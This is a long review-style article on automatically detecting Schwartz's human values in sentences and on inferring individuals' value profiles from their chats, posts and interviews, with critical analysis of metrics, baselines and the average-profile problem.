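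The same study gives a real example of misleading accuracy. Its fine-tuned BERT had an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.41. The 2023 baseline that assigned every value had a recall of 1, so its F1 of 0.26 implies that about 15% of the possible labels were positive. A program that assigned no values would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than BERT.

### What helped in the 2026 studies

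Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso published four studies in 2026 that change one part of a detector at a time. Two are named above. Of the others, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* tests whether to detect groups of values first, and *Beyond Independent Labels* tests whether the circular order of the values helps.

All four studies use the English sentences from the 2024 competition: 44,758 for training, 14,904 for choosing settings, and 14,569 for the final test. Sentences from the same document are all in the same set. The studies are careful comparisons, but they share a dataset and authors, so they don't confirm one another on other kinds of text.

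| Change | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the decision threshold | 0.282 | 0.315 |
| Average three trained models instead of using the best one | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| First decide whether the sentence expresses any value | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Show a trained model the surrounding article | 0.260 | 0.285 |
| Show a large model without training the surrounding article | 0.215 | 0.171 |
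| Replace the trained model with a larger one | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Add two notes about values to the article | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Use the circular order to choose labels | 0.293 | 0.294 |

The studies used different versions of DeBERTa and different settings, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

Lowering the threshold, the score above which the program counts a value as present, was the easiest change and gave the largest gain. If a value appears in 1% of sentences, a trained model rarely gives it a score above 0.5, even for good candidates. A threshold of about 0.3 finds more of them but also produces some false alarms. The gain appeared in all three training runs and was larger for another model, RoBERTa, whose score rose from 0.267 to 0.309. Adding word counts, topics or the two previous sentences improved the score by at most 0.005, which is no more than the difference between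 training runs. A paper that compares a new method at its best threshold with an old one at 0.5 could therefore report a three-point gain that comes entirely from the threshold.

Detecting a group of values before the individual values showed no reliable benefit in these tests. One model decides whether the group is present, which should be easier to learn because a group is more common than any value in it. A second model can assign the group's values only if the first detects the group, so it can't recover a value whose group the first has missed. If the second model would find 50% of the sentences about tradition by itself, and the first lets through 80% of those, recall falls to 40%. Filtering can raise precision, but here it didn't raise it enough. For seven of eight groups, the best filtered detector scored 0.004 to 0.018 lower than the best direct one. Each result comes from a single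 training run, so the smaller differences mean little.

Filtered detectors can still get misleadingly high scores if researchers test them only on the sentences that pass the filter. For growth and self-protection, two broad groups of values that together cover the circle, a filter for sentences with any value raised the score on the validation sentences from 0.58 to 0.77. The 0.77 excluded the values that the filter had missed and many sentences in which the detector could have wrongly found a value. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the filter.

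**Surrounding text.** A trained DeBERTa model scored higher when given the article around a sentence, most of all for hedonism, face and tradition, whose scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10. These values often depend on the situation a sentence refers to. However, among the sentences whose labels changed, 25% became entirely correct and 18% stopped being correct. Adding two sentences on either side raised the smaller DeBERTa's score but lowered the larger one's from 0.242 to 0.207. All three large language models, which had no training on the task, did worse with the whole article, perhaps because they labelled values from other sentences.

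**Larger models.** The larger DeBERTa has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one but scored lower with every amount of context. The large language models, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, reached at most 0.241, compared with 0.314 for the best trained model. This mainly compares models trained on the task with models that were not. Examples in the prompt can help. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the validation sentences rose from 0.141 with one example to 0.182 with 20. The large models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

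**Reference material.** Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes that define the values and explain how to tell similar ones apart. In one note, for example, they recommend labelling sentences about protecting families or neighbourhoods as personal safety, and sentences about borders or public order as the stability of society. For each text, the program added the two notes with the most similar content. This raised the scores of all five models by 0.013 to 0.030 with every amount of context. Similarly, in *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, an entry in the 2023 competition, a model that compared arguments with descriptions of the values did better than ordinary classifiers.

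To find out why the notes helped, the researchers replaced them with two random notes from the same collection. When Gemma, the smallest of the large language models, read whole articles, it gained almost nothing from random notes but 0.020 more from relevant ones. The trained DeBERTa scored 0.311 with random notes and 0.314 with relevant ones, so random notes gave it nearly all of the gain. The researchers think it learned the definitions during training. Another possibility is that any extra text makes training more robust, which they could have tested with notes on an unrelated subject.

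Relevant notes can also cause errors. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain its standard of living. DeBERTa first labelled this as caring, then correctly changed the label to the stability of society when given the article and notes on that value. But with notes, it also added the stability of society to another sentence in the article, which the raters had labelled only as following rules.

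Ordinary detectors decide on each value separately, so they can assign opposite values to a sentence on weak evidence. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, the program scores whole sets of labels instead. It adds up the evidence for each label in a set, adds a bonus for each pair of close neighbours on the circle of values, and subtracts a penalty for each pair of near-opposites. It then chooses the set with the highest score. In one sentence about control over people, for example, it removed incorrect labels for dependability and justice.

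It changed the labels of only about 2.5% of the sentences, and F1 stayed almost the same. The researchers also measured how far the errors departed from the circle. This measure fell from 0.563 to 0.548 with the real circle and stayed at about 0.563 with a randomly reordered one. But the measure uses the real circle, so it favours a program that also uses it. Researchers can therefore make labels fit the theory slightly better without losing accuracy, but the result doesn't show that the labels become more correct.

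### Which values remain hard

Rare values are usually harder to detect. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the eight values that appear in under 2% of sentences had an average F1 of 0.238, and the six that appear in over 4% averaged 0.402. But frequency explains only part of the difference:

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
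| Freedom of action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Not upsetting others | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

People write about nature and tradition with distinctive words, such as "climate" or "heritage", so a model can learn to detect these values from fewer examples. Freedom of action appears more often but has no such vocabulary. More labelled sentences might help with humility, which appears in only 31 test sentences, but would probably help less with freedom of action. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, no model scored as high as 0.18 in any setting for humility, freedom of thought or not upsetting others.

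In many of its mistakes, the detector confuses similar values, such as excitement and pleasure. After adjusting for how often each value appears, *Human Values in a Single Sentence* finds that the ten pairs of values the detector confused most were an average of 3.3 steps apart on the circle, compared with 5 for random pairs. Some of these mistakes are reasonable readings that the raters happened not to choose.

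### What a high score means, and how to check it

A high F1 means the detector reproduces the raters' consensus about similar texts. Even a perfect score would not show that a writer holds the values detected in their text, and Yeste and Rosso warn against treating such labels as evidence of that.

Anyone planning to use a detector should first check its score for each value. A detector with a macro F1 of 0.33 might be good enough for a study of how newspapers write about nature, but it would be useless for a study of humility.

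The next check is to test the detector on labeled text from the source being studied, since the 2023 winner lost more than half of its score on newspaper texts. A random sample of 300 sentences would contain only about three examples of a value that appears in 1% of them, so it helps to add sentences that the detector scored highly and to correct for this oversampling when calculating recall.

A detector can score higher on one source than another just because more of that source's sentences express values. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the detector scored 0.254 on sentences originally written in English and 0.320 on sentences machine-translated into English. Only 28% of the original English sentences expressed any value, compared with 54% of the translated ones, and F1 tends to be lower when labels are rarer. When the researchers compared samples with similar numbers of values,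 the detector no longer scored higher on translated text.

Users should also repeat their analysis with different thresholds. In the hedonism example above, the detector marked 15 sentences when only 10 expressed the value, and a lower threshold would have marked more. If one newspaper seems to appeal to security more than another at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.2 or 0.4, the finding depends on the choice of threshold. Choosing a separate threshold for each label can lower scores when there are few examples. In Yeste and Rosso's study of value groups, it lowered the average score for openness and conservation from 0.42 to 0.38.

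Finally, a second person should label the same test sentences, so that users can calculate her F1 against the existing labels. The four 2026 studies compare detectors with the final labels and with each other, but not with another person, so it is hard to say how good a macro F1 of 0.33 is. If a second trained rater scored 0.35, the detector would be nearly as good as a person at this task, and its remaining errors would mostly reflect unclear sentences or definitions. If she scored 0.70, the detector would be missing much of what people can see in the text.

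## Inferring one person's values from their writing

A detector labels one text at a time. To describe a text's writer, researchers collect more of their writing, score it for each value, combine the scores into a value profile, and compare the profile with the writer's answers to the PVQ.

Combining the scores takes some care, because much of what people write reveals little about their values. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built a program that combines such scores for private chats. It splits a chat into separate conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model then rates how strongly the person expresses each of Schwartz's 10 values in each conversation, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5. The model also scores, from 0 to 100, how much the conversation reveals about the person's values in general (I) and how clearly it shows the value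 in question (C). The weight of each rating is (0.2 + 0.8 × I/100) × C/100.

Suppose Mia spends an evening messaging a friend to support them through a divorce. The model rates her benevolence 5, with I = 90 and C = 80. It rates her benevolence 2 in a short exchange about a parking space, with I = 10 and C = 30. The weights are 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.736 and 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, so her benevolence score is (5 × 0.736 + 2 × 0.084) / 0.82, or about 4.7. A plain average would be 3.5.

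Other researchers give a language model everything the person wrote and have it fill in the questionnaire as that person, without using separate scores.

Researchers can compare a program's scores with people's own answers in two ways. They can take one value, such as security, and check whether the people the program scores highest on it also rate it higher than other people do. Or they can take one person and check whether the program ranks that person's values in the same order as the person's own answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, calculates a correlation for each comparison. The two correlations can differ a lot, because a program can order each person's values quite well and still fail to identify which of two people cares more about security.

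### Counting words

The early studies counted words. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 people write about their most important values and about what they had done in the past week, and fill in an earlier questionnaire by Schwartz. The researchers used a program to find groups of words that people tended to use together, such as words about faith or family, rather than starting from Schwartz's list of values. These themes were better than the questionnaire at predicting what people said they had done. The comparison somewhat favours the text, because the same people wrote about both their values and their week, and someone who likes writing about church will probably mention it both times.

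In *Development and Validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) listed words for each of Schwartz's 10 values and tested the lists on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. For seven of the values, people's dictionary scores correlated consistently with their questionnaire scores, at between .1 and .4.

Correlations of this size provide some information about groups but little about individuals. Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher dictionary score also rates the value higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 53% for a correlation of .1 and 63% for .4, compared with 50% by chance.

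Records of behaviour did not predict values much better. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) used a month of web browsing or smartphone data from 7,633 Americans to predict their demographic attributes and values. The models predicted demographic attributes well but values less well. They describe the results of two earlier attempts, one based on word use on social media and one on Facebook Likes, as low too. They expected people to express their morals more clearly in what they write than in which sites they visit, which is a reason to return to text with a better way of analysing it than a word list.

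### Filling in the questionnaire from chats

Yun and colleagues used a language model to infer people's values from their messages to a chatbot. The 20 participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. On average, each sent 159 messages over 24 days.

The model's answers to the PVQ matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Uniform random guessing on the six-point scale would give 16.7% and 44.4%. This is a weak baseline, because anyone who knows that most people rate caring highly can beat it without reading any messages.

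The study also reports a weighted kappa for each value. Like the kappa for agreement between raters, it corrects for chance, but it penalises large differences more than small ones. A model that gave every participant the same rating for a value would score 0.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
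| Caring for one's own circle | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Following rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model came within one point far more often for freedom of thought than for humility, yet it could tell who was humble and had almost no idea who valued freedom of thought more than others did. The likely reason is that most participants gave freedom of thought similar ratings, so a safe guess was close for nearly everyone. (All the percentages correspond to 63 answers per value, three each from 21 people, so the table may include someone besides the 20 participants.)

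Each participant also saw two unlabelled charts, one drawn from their own survey answers and one from the model's, and chose the chart that represented their values better. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. Some of the five who preferred the model's chart blamed the survey. A marketer said she had misread some questions, and a café worker said the model did well on the items where his answer would have been "it depends".

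When a model wrote answers in participants' names, the answers got 77% for sounding like the person if the model used their chats, and 73% if it used only their 19 questionnaire scores. The ratings reflect both content and style, and the chats showed the model how each person writes as well as what they think. So the model may have learned little about a person's opinions from a month of chats beyond what it could get from the questionnaire scores.

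The model also tended to overstate how much participants valued independence and to understate how much they valued tradition and power. For example, it rated one doctoral student 2 on being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had rated himself 5, and he called the model's reasoning "super forced".

### When silence counts as indifference

Many of the model's low ratings were for topics that people hadn't raised. The participant who never talked about national security had given it a 5 himself, but when he read the model's explanation for its rating of 2, he began to agree with it and said that he just didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. People rarely discuss things they can take for granted, so someone in a safe country may care a great deal about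 safety without mentioning it to a chatbot.

Koo and colleagues let their model answer "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence for or against a value, and the program leaves that conversation out of the average. In early tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up, which can lower a score substantially. Suppose tradition comes up in two of Tom's 10 conversations and is rated 4 each time. His score for tradition is 4 if the program ignores the other eight conversations, but (2 × 4 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 1.6 if it counts each of them as a 1.

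A model that answers "no data" too readily will miss indirect evidence. Another of Yun and colleagues' participants, a history graduate on his way to law school, had never discussed national security either. The model still rated him 5, citing his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans to study law. He had also answered 5, and the model's rating impressed him.

A sensible compromise would be to let the model guess but record which ratings rest on direct evidence. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for values the person had discussed and values they hadn't. Yun and colleagues don't make this split, so it's unclear how much of the model's error comes from misreading what people said and how much from guessing about values they didn't mention.

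### Interviews with 645 people

An interviewer can ask about subjects that people would not bring up themselves. *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, an article on the technology news site CNews, describes a study in which researchers at St Petersburg State University and two other Russian institutes interviewed 645 people. The results appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*. After the interview, each person filled in questionnaires covering 38 measures of personality, values, moral and social attitudes, and attitudes to material goods. Five language models read the interviews and predicted each person's answers.

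The models did best on characteristics that people describe fairly directly, such as religiosity and extraversion. They did worse on hidden anxiety, hedonism, ideas about justice, and motives that are less obvious in speech. Detectors also do better on tradition than on hedonism.

The models also idealised people. They overestimated kindness and honesty and underestimated narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and attachment to material things. Yun and colleagues found something similar for power, which includes wealth. This may be because developers train chatbots to be polite about people. It may also be because interviewees present themselves well, though they have the same motive to do so in a questionnaire.

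This matters less if the model rates everyone's honesty one point too high, because the order of the people is still right and researchers can subtract the point. But if it rates nearly everyone as very honest, the ratings lose the differences between people, and no correction can restore them. CNews gives no correlations or averages, so it is unclear which happened.

The researchers also varied how much of each interview the models received. More text did not reliably improve the predictions, and for some measures a shorter, more relevant extract worked better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Facebook posts and a personality questionnaire. Adding posts did not systematically reduce the error. GPT-4's error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of three open models fluctuated.

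Adding more of a person's writing may not improve the inference much. Models may overlook details in long texts, and although more text reduces random error, such as the effect of one bad day, it does not correct for the person's choice of subjects. After 500 messages about work, another 500 about work will mostly make the model's estimate of how that person talks about work more precise.

### The average-profile problem

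A program can seem to infer each person's values when it has only learned what people value in general. Suppose three people fill in a questionnaire on five values, and the program gives everyone the same ranking of those values.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power | Correlation with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, for everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
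| Mia | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Tom | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Lena | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |

Each person's ranking differs from the program's by one swap of adjacent values, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The program achieves this high average correlation without using anything these people wrote. But it ranks security third for everyone, so its rankings don't show that Tom cares about security more than Mia does.

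Real people differ more than these three, but the average profile can still predict their values well. We can treat a person's score for each value as the average person's score plus a personal departure, and assume that the departures are unrelated to the averages. If the averages account for a share s of the variation within a typical profile, the average profile will correlate with it at √s. The average profile could therefore match the correlation of 0.58 that Yun and colleagues report, without any chats, if priorities that people share account for about a third of the variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

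The kappas in the same study show that the model learned something about individuals. They average about 0.25 over the 19 values. A program that gave everyone the same rating for a value would score 0, or slightly more if it used a different average for each of the value's three items. So the model could tell people apart to some extent, but less well than the correlation of 0.58 suggests. The same doubt applies to the 30.1% and 63.6%, as the result for freedom of thought shows.

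The dictionary correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 each compare different people on a single value, so predicting the average profile for everyone can't produce them. Comparing them directly with 0.58, which is a different kind of figure, would overstate how much language models have improved on word lists.

Researchers can check for the problem in several ways:

- They can compare the profile inferred for Mia with Tom's answers. If it fits him as well as it fits her, it contains nothing personal. This needs no new data, and Yun and colleagues could do it with their 20 participants.
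- They can subtract the average person's score for each value from both the predictions and the answers before correlating them. Only personal departures then count.
- They can plot the error, meaning the prediction minus the person's answer, against the answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* calculates the slope of this line. A program that answers 4 for everyone is 2 too high for a person who answered 2 and 2 too low for one who answered 6, so its slope is −1. Perfect predictions would have a slope of 0.

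The slope needs one correction because questionnaire scores also contain error. Schwartz reports an average reliability of .72 for the values in the PVQ. At that reliability, even a program that predicted everyone's true values exactly would have a slope of about −0.28, because very high scores are partly due to chance. A slope near −0.28 would therefore be excellent, and a slope near −1 would mean that the program has learned almost nothing about individuals.

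Di Cursi and colleagues tested for the problem directly, though on personality traits rather than values. They gave GPT-4 and three open models a person's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with the same model's answers without any posts, and with answers drawn at random from the range typical of the population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, the predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other.

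The researchers then gave the models a person's actual trait scores and no posts. GPT-4 turned these into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Its difficulty therefore lay mainly in inferring the traits from the posts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make these inferences better. Facebook updates may also contain less about a person than an interview or a month of chats. Studies of values could use the same baselines, without which a correlation between profiles is hard to interpret.

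The St Petersburg study compared predictions with each person's real answers, and CNews presents this as a test of whether models predict individuals rather than imitate an average person. But as the example of Mia, Tom and Lena shows, this comparison is not enough to rule out that a model is predicting the average profile for everyone. The finding that models handle religiosity better than hedonism is more informative if it comes from correlations across people, but CNews doesn't say whether it does.

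### Different profiles for different audiences

The methods described so far give each person one profile, but people write differently to a boss, a mother and a group of friends. Koo and colleagues built their program to measure these differences. Eighteen people, most of them young, uploaded 79 chat histories from services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the program made a separate profile for each relationship.

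To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers held back 30% of the conversations and had the program use only the value scores to predict which relationship each conversation came from. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 people.

Before seeing any results, participants had also said whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship than in another. When they chose one relationship over the other, they agreed with the program 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The questions covered the largest differences the program had found for each person, so agreement about a randomly chosen difference would probably be lower.

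Some of the differences come from the subject of the chat. One man's group for speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) showed a lot of achievement because its members talked about improving their times. Other differences reflect a person's role. One student showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, so neither chat correctly measures how much he values power.

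The profiles also depend on what is missing from the chats. One participant texted his friends but called his father about anything serious. In another man's chats, the threatening and religious language was an inside joke about *The Exorcist*.

Koo and colleagues therefore describe these profiles as demonstrated values, meaning what a person expresses in one relationship, rather than as estimates of the person's PVQ scores. One participant observed that he valued achievement far more than he showed in his conversations. Schwartz defines values as aims that hold across situations, so a gap like this doesn't mean that either measure is wrong.

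Building a single profile requires choosing how to combine scores from different relationships. Suppose Lena scores 4.5 for achievement in 800 messages to colleagues and 2.5 in 200 messages to her family. Averaging over messages gives 4.1, while averaging over the two relationships gives 3.5. The first average depends heavily on how many messages she sends for work. Most studies avoid this choice by using one source, such as Facebook or a chatbot, but their profiles still describe how a person writes for that audience. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues compared herself to the moon because people see only one side of it.

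Koo and colleagues also checked their ratings against Schwartz's circle. Across conversations, neighbouring values had an average correlation of .26 and opposite values had one of −.17, as the theory predicts. This is weaker support than it looks, because they had prompted the language model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. It may have used the theory to rate neighbouring values alike, whatever the person wrote.

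### Tests on simulated people

Collecting private writing and questionnaires from the same people is slow and raises privacy problems, so some researchers test their programs on simulated people. To test EAVIT, their detector for values in arguments, Zhu and colleagues used 20 real people's answers to 10 questions about Schwartz's values from the World Values Survey, an international poll. They gave GPT-4 each person's answers and had it write opinions on 20 social topics as that person. EAVIT labelled the values in these texts, and the researchers combined the labels for each person and compared them with the survey answers. EAVIT's average accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and at most 0.71 for GPT-4o alone.

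The test is circular because GPT-4 wrote the texts from the same survey answers used to score the detector. If those answers include a high rating for tradition, GPT-4 is likely to mention tradition in the opinions it writes, and the detector only has to find it there. Real people don't base their writing on survey answers. They also change the subject and make jokes, and they may never write about most of these topics.

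Zhu and colleagues suggest that people could be more honest in their writing than in a survey, since a selfish person is unlikely to admit in a questionnaire that they don't care about others but may reveal it on social media. Their experiment can't test this. If a selfish person claimed in the survey to care about others, GPT-4 would write caring opinions for them, and the detector would be counted as correct for finding those opinions.

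The 0.78 also doesn't show whether Zhu and colleagues' program does better than predicting the average profile for everyone. They compare it with other detectors, but not with one that gives every person the most common answer for each value. If most of the 20 people said that helping others was important to them, such a program would be right about most of them on that value.

Simulated people are still useful for ruling programs out, because a program that can't find values in texts written to express them is unlikely to find them in someone's everyday messages.

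### When the questionnaire is the faulty measure

All these comparisons treat the person's own answers as correct, but those answers are sometimes wrong. In the study by Yun and colleagues, an engineer read the model's reasons and realised he had misunderstood some of the questions. A Korean participant said that people from her country tend to pick the middle of the scale, and that she might give stronger answers a second time. A literature student's answer to the item about a "secure and stable" country partly reflected how the wording sounded to her. She hesitated over it and asked, "Do I sound like a Republican if I say I want that?"

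The questionnaire may measure some values poorly. Its three items for each value should agree with one another, and Cronbach's alpha measures how well they do, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The median alpha for the participants' answers was .72, but alpha was only .29 for tolerance and .18 for freedom of thought. If the reliability for freedom of thought really was .18 in this group, even a perfect measure of people's true values would correlate with their scores at only about √.18, or .42. The model's kappa of 0.01 for this value is therefore weak evidence against the model. These alphas are rough estimates because they come from only about 20 people, and in a group that mostly agrees about a value, alpha will be low even if the items are good.

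The model's answers had a median alpha of .78, slightly higher than the participants', but they were not necessarily more accurate. A wrong estimate of a person, applied to all three items, still produces very consistent answers. For following rules, the model's alpha was .78 but its kappa was 0.12.

On wealth, the opposite happened. The model's answers to the three items were inconsistent (alpha = −.12), while the participants' answers were more consistent (alpha = .60). The model seems to have distinguished between wanting to be rich, wanting the power that money brings and wanting to show off expensive things. Participants who wanted one tended to want the others, so these distinctions made the model's predictions worse.

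When people judge whether their own rating or the model's was right, they have usually already read the model's explanation. These explanations were fluent, written in the first person and full of details from the participant's life. Some people changed their minds for good reasons, such as noticing that they had misread a question, but others may just have been persuaded. Researchers could separate these cases by clarifying what the disputed items mean and having people answer them again before they see any explanation. If a participant then moves towards the model's rating, the original answer was probably a mistake.

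For other disagreements, researchers need a third source of evidence, such as ratings by close friends or records of how people spend their time and money. If a profile from text predicted these better than the questionnaire did, that would be a good reason to trust the text where the two differ. Boyd and colleagues found a similar result in 2015, but the behaviour they predicted came from people's own written accounts. Yun and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all check their profiles against what people say about themselves, so none of them can show that a program can describe someone's values more accurately than that person can.

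## Predicting a person's answers from their values

An accurate value profile helps predict someone's answers only if people with different values tend to answer differently. Psychologists have studied how much their answers differ, mostly by comparing people's responses to values questionnaires with their attitudes and self-reported behavior.

### How strongly values go with attitudes and behaviour

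Most studies find weak to moderate correlations between values and behaviour, according to *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022). Psychologists usually call a correlation of .1 weak and .3 moderate. Suppose how much people value tradition correlates at .3 with how often they attend religious services, and both follow a bell curve. Then about 60% of people above the median on tradition would also be above the median on attendance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

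Some values predict behaviour better than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition related strongly to behaviour, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. A likely reason is social pressure, since most people keep their promises and look after sick relatives whatever they value most. A person's value profile should therefore predict whether they will try skydiving better than whether they will help a colleague move house.

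Lee and colleagues found that the relation between a value and behaviour is also stronger among people who rate that value highly. This held even for behaviour limited by circumstances, such as spending on clothes and shoes. A person's highest scores are therefore probably the most useful part of their profile.

Values also predict attitudes. *Attitudes and Values* (2021), a review by Hanel, Foad and Maio, reports that people who value universalism tend to view immigrants more favourably and people who value conservation less favourably. But a value predicts an attitude mainly when the person sees a connection between the two, and people connect the same value with different things. When people in Brazil, India and the UK were asked for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all their children the same, some of equal pay for women and others of ending racism. Within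 each country, it was rare for more than half the people to give the same example for a value. Two people with the same score for equality could therefore disagree about a law on equal pay.

A single act is harder to predict than a habit. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, distinguish how important a value is to someone in general from how important it is in a particular situation. Someone who values benevolence is quicker to notice when somebody needs help, but doesn't act on that value all day. They also point out that people can do the same thing for opposite reasons. If some people run a marathon for excitement and others because it is a family tradition, marathon running may correlate with neither stimulation nor tradition, even though values motivated every runner.

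Values may also add little once a program knows someone's more specific opinions. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which people chose, in made-up situations, between two actions that expressed different values. Their values predicted their choices, but not after the researchers controlled for how attractive each person found the two actions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from self-reports, and it doesn't establish that values cause the behaviour. *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values* (Fischer, 2017) reviews studies of speeches, texts and rituals which suggest that values often follow behaviour. Someone who takes a job in a bank may come to value wealth more. Her values would then match her choice of job, even though her earlier values might not have predicted it.

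### How errors compound

When a program infers a value from text and then predicts an answer from that value, the correlations of the two steps multiply, unless the text gives other clues to the answer. For example, the best word-list estimates of a value correlated at .4 with people's real scores. If those scores correlate at .3 with an attitude, predictions made from the estimates correlate with the attitude at only .12.

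Predicting what the person will do adds another step. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behaviour. If values affect the behaviour only through this attitude, the correlation between values and behaviour is .12 × .38, or about .05.

| Prediction | Correlation | Correct about which side of the median a person is on |
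|---|---|---|
| Value, from text | .40 | 63% |
| Attitude, from the person's real value | .30 | 60% |
| Attitude, from the value inferred from text | .12 | 54% |
| Behaviour, from the value inferred from text | .05 | 51% |

Better inference from text could raise the correlation with the attitude only to .30, the figure for a perfect estimate of the value. Using several values helps more. Four unrelated values that each correlate with an attitude at .3 would have a combined correlation of √(4 × .3²) = .6. With estimates from text, which each correlate at .12, the figure would be √(4 × .12²) = .24. Real values overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller.

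Predicting answers directly from the text skips the step of estimating values. Suppose Lena mentions that she has sold her car and cycles to work, and a survey asks her about new cycle lanes. A value detector might count the message as weak evidence that she cares about nature. A model that predicts her answer directly can use the fact that she cycles. If that fact correlates at .3 with her answer, the value estimate correlates at .12, and the two are uncorrelated with each other, together they correlate with the answer at √(.12² + .3²), or about .32.

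A profile written from a text can't contain more information about a person's answers than the text does. But models overlook details in long texts, so a short profile could lead to better predictions. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Writing a profile from past ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using people's past ratings rather than their chats, as in other studies. They split each person's ratings at random into two sets. One language model, the encoder, read the first set and described in plain language the values that might explain it. Another model, the decoder, read this profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to the items in the second set. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so the results apply to people whose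 ratings were not used to train it.

They trained only the decoder. Training both models together might have taught the encoder to pass on information in odd wordings that only the decoder could interpret. They also trained decoders that received the person's demographics, their earlier ratings themselves (the demonstrations), or nothing about the person.

To compare these, the researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's loss. The loss for one rating is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes are costly. Suppose the average losses are as follows:

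| Information about the person | Average loss | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Demographics | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Value profile | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The reduction is the amount of usable information. In this invented example, the profile preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the information in the demonstrations.

This measure deals with the average-profile problem because the decoder given no information about the person has still learned how people in general rate such items. A profile describing the average person would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.

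The experiment used six datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions from a US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity in conversations with AI | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions in the UK | 259 | 3,100 |
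| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

Demonstrations were generally the most useful, followed by profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics beat profiles because they included political affiliation, which predicts political opinions well. Elsewhere demographics helped little. On the four large datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the information in the demonstrations. The results for the two small datasets were much noisier.

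The 70% is less impressive than it may sound, because it is a share of what the demonstrations provide. If they reduce the loss only slightly, the profiles reduce it even less. Also, one of the four large datasets, ValuePrism, contains no individual people. GPT-4 wrote its entries, and the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater. A profile for the "rater" called honesty is easier to write than one for a person who cares about honesty among many other things.

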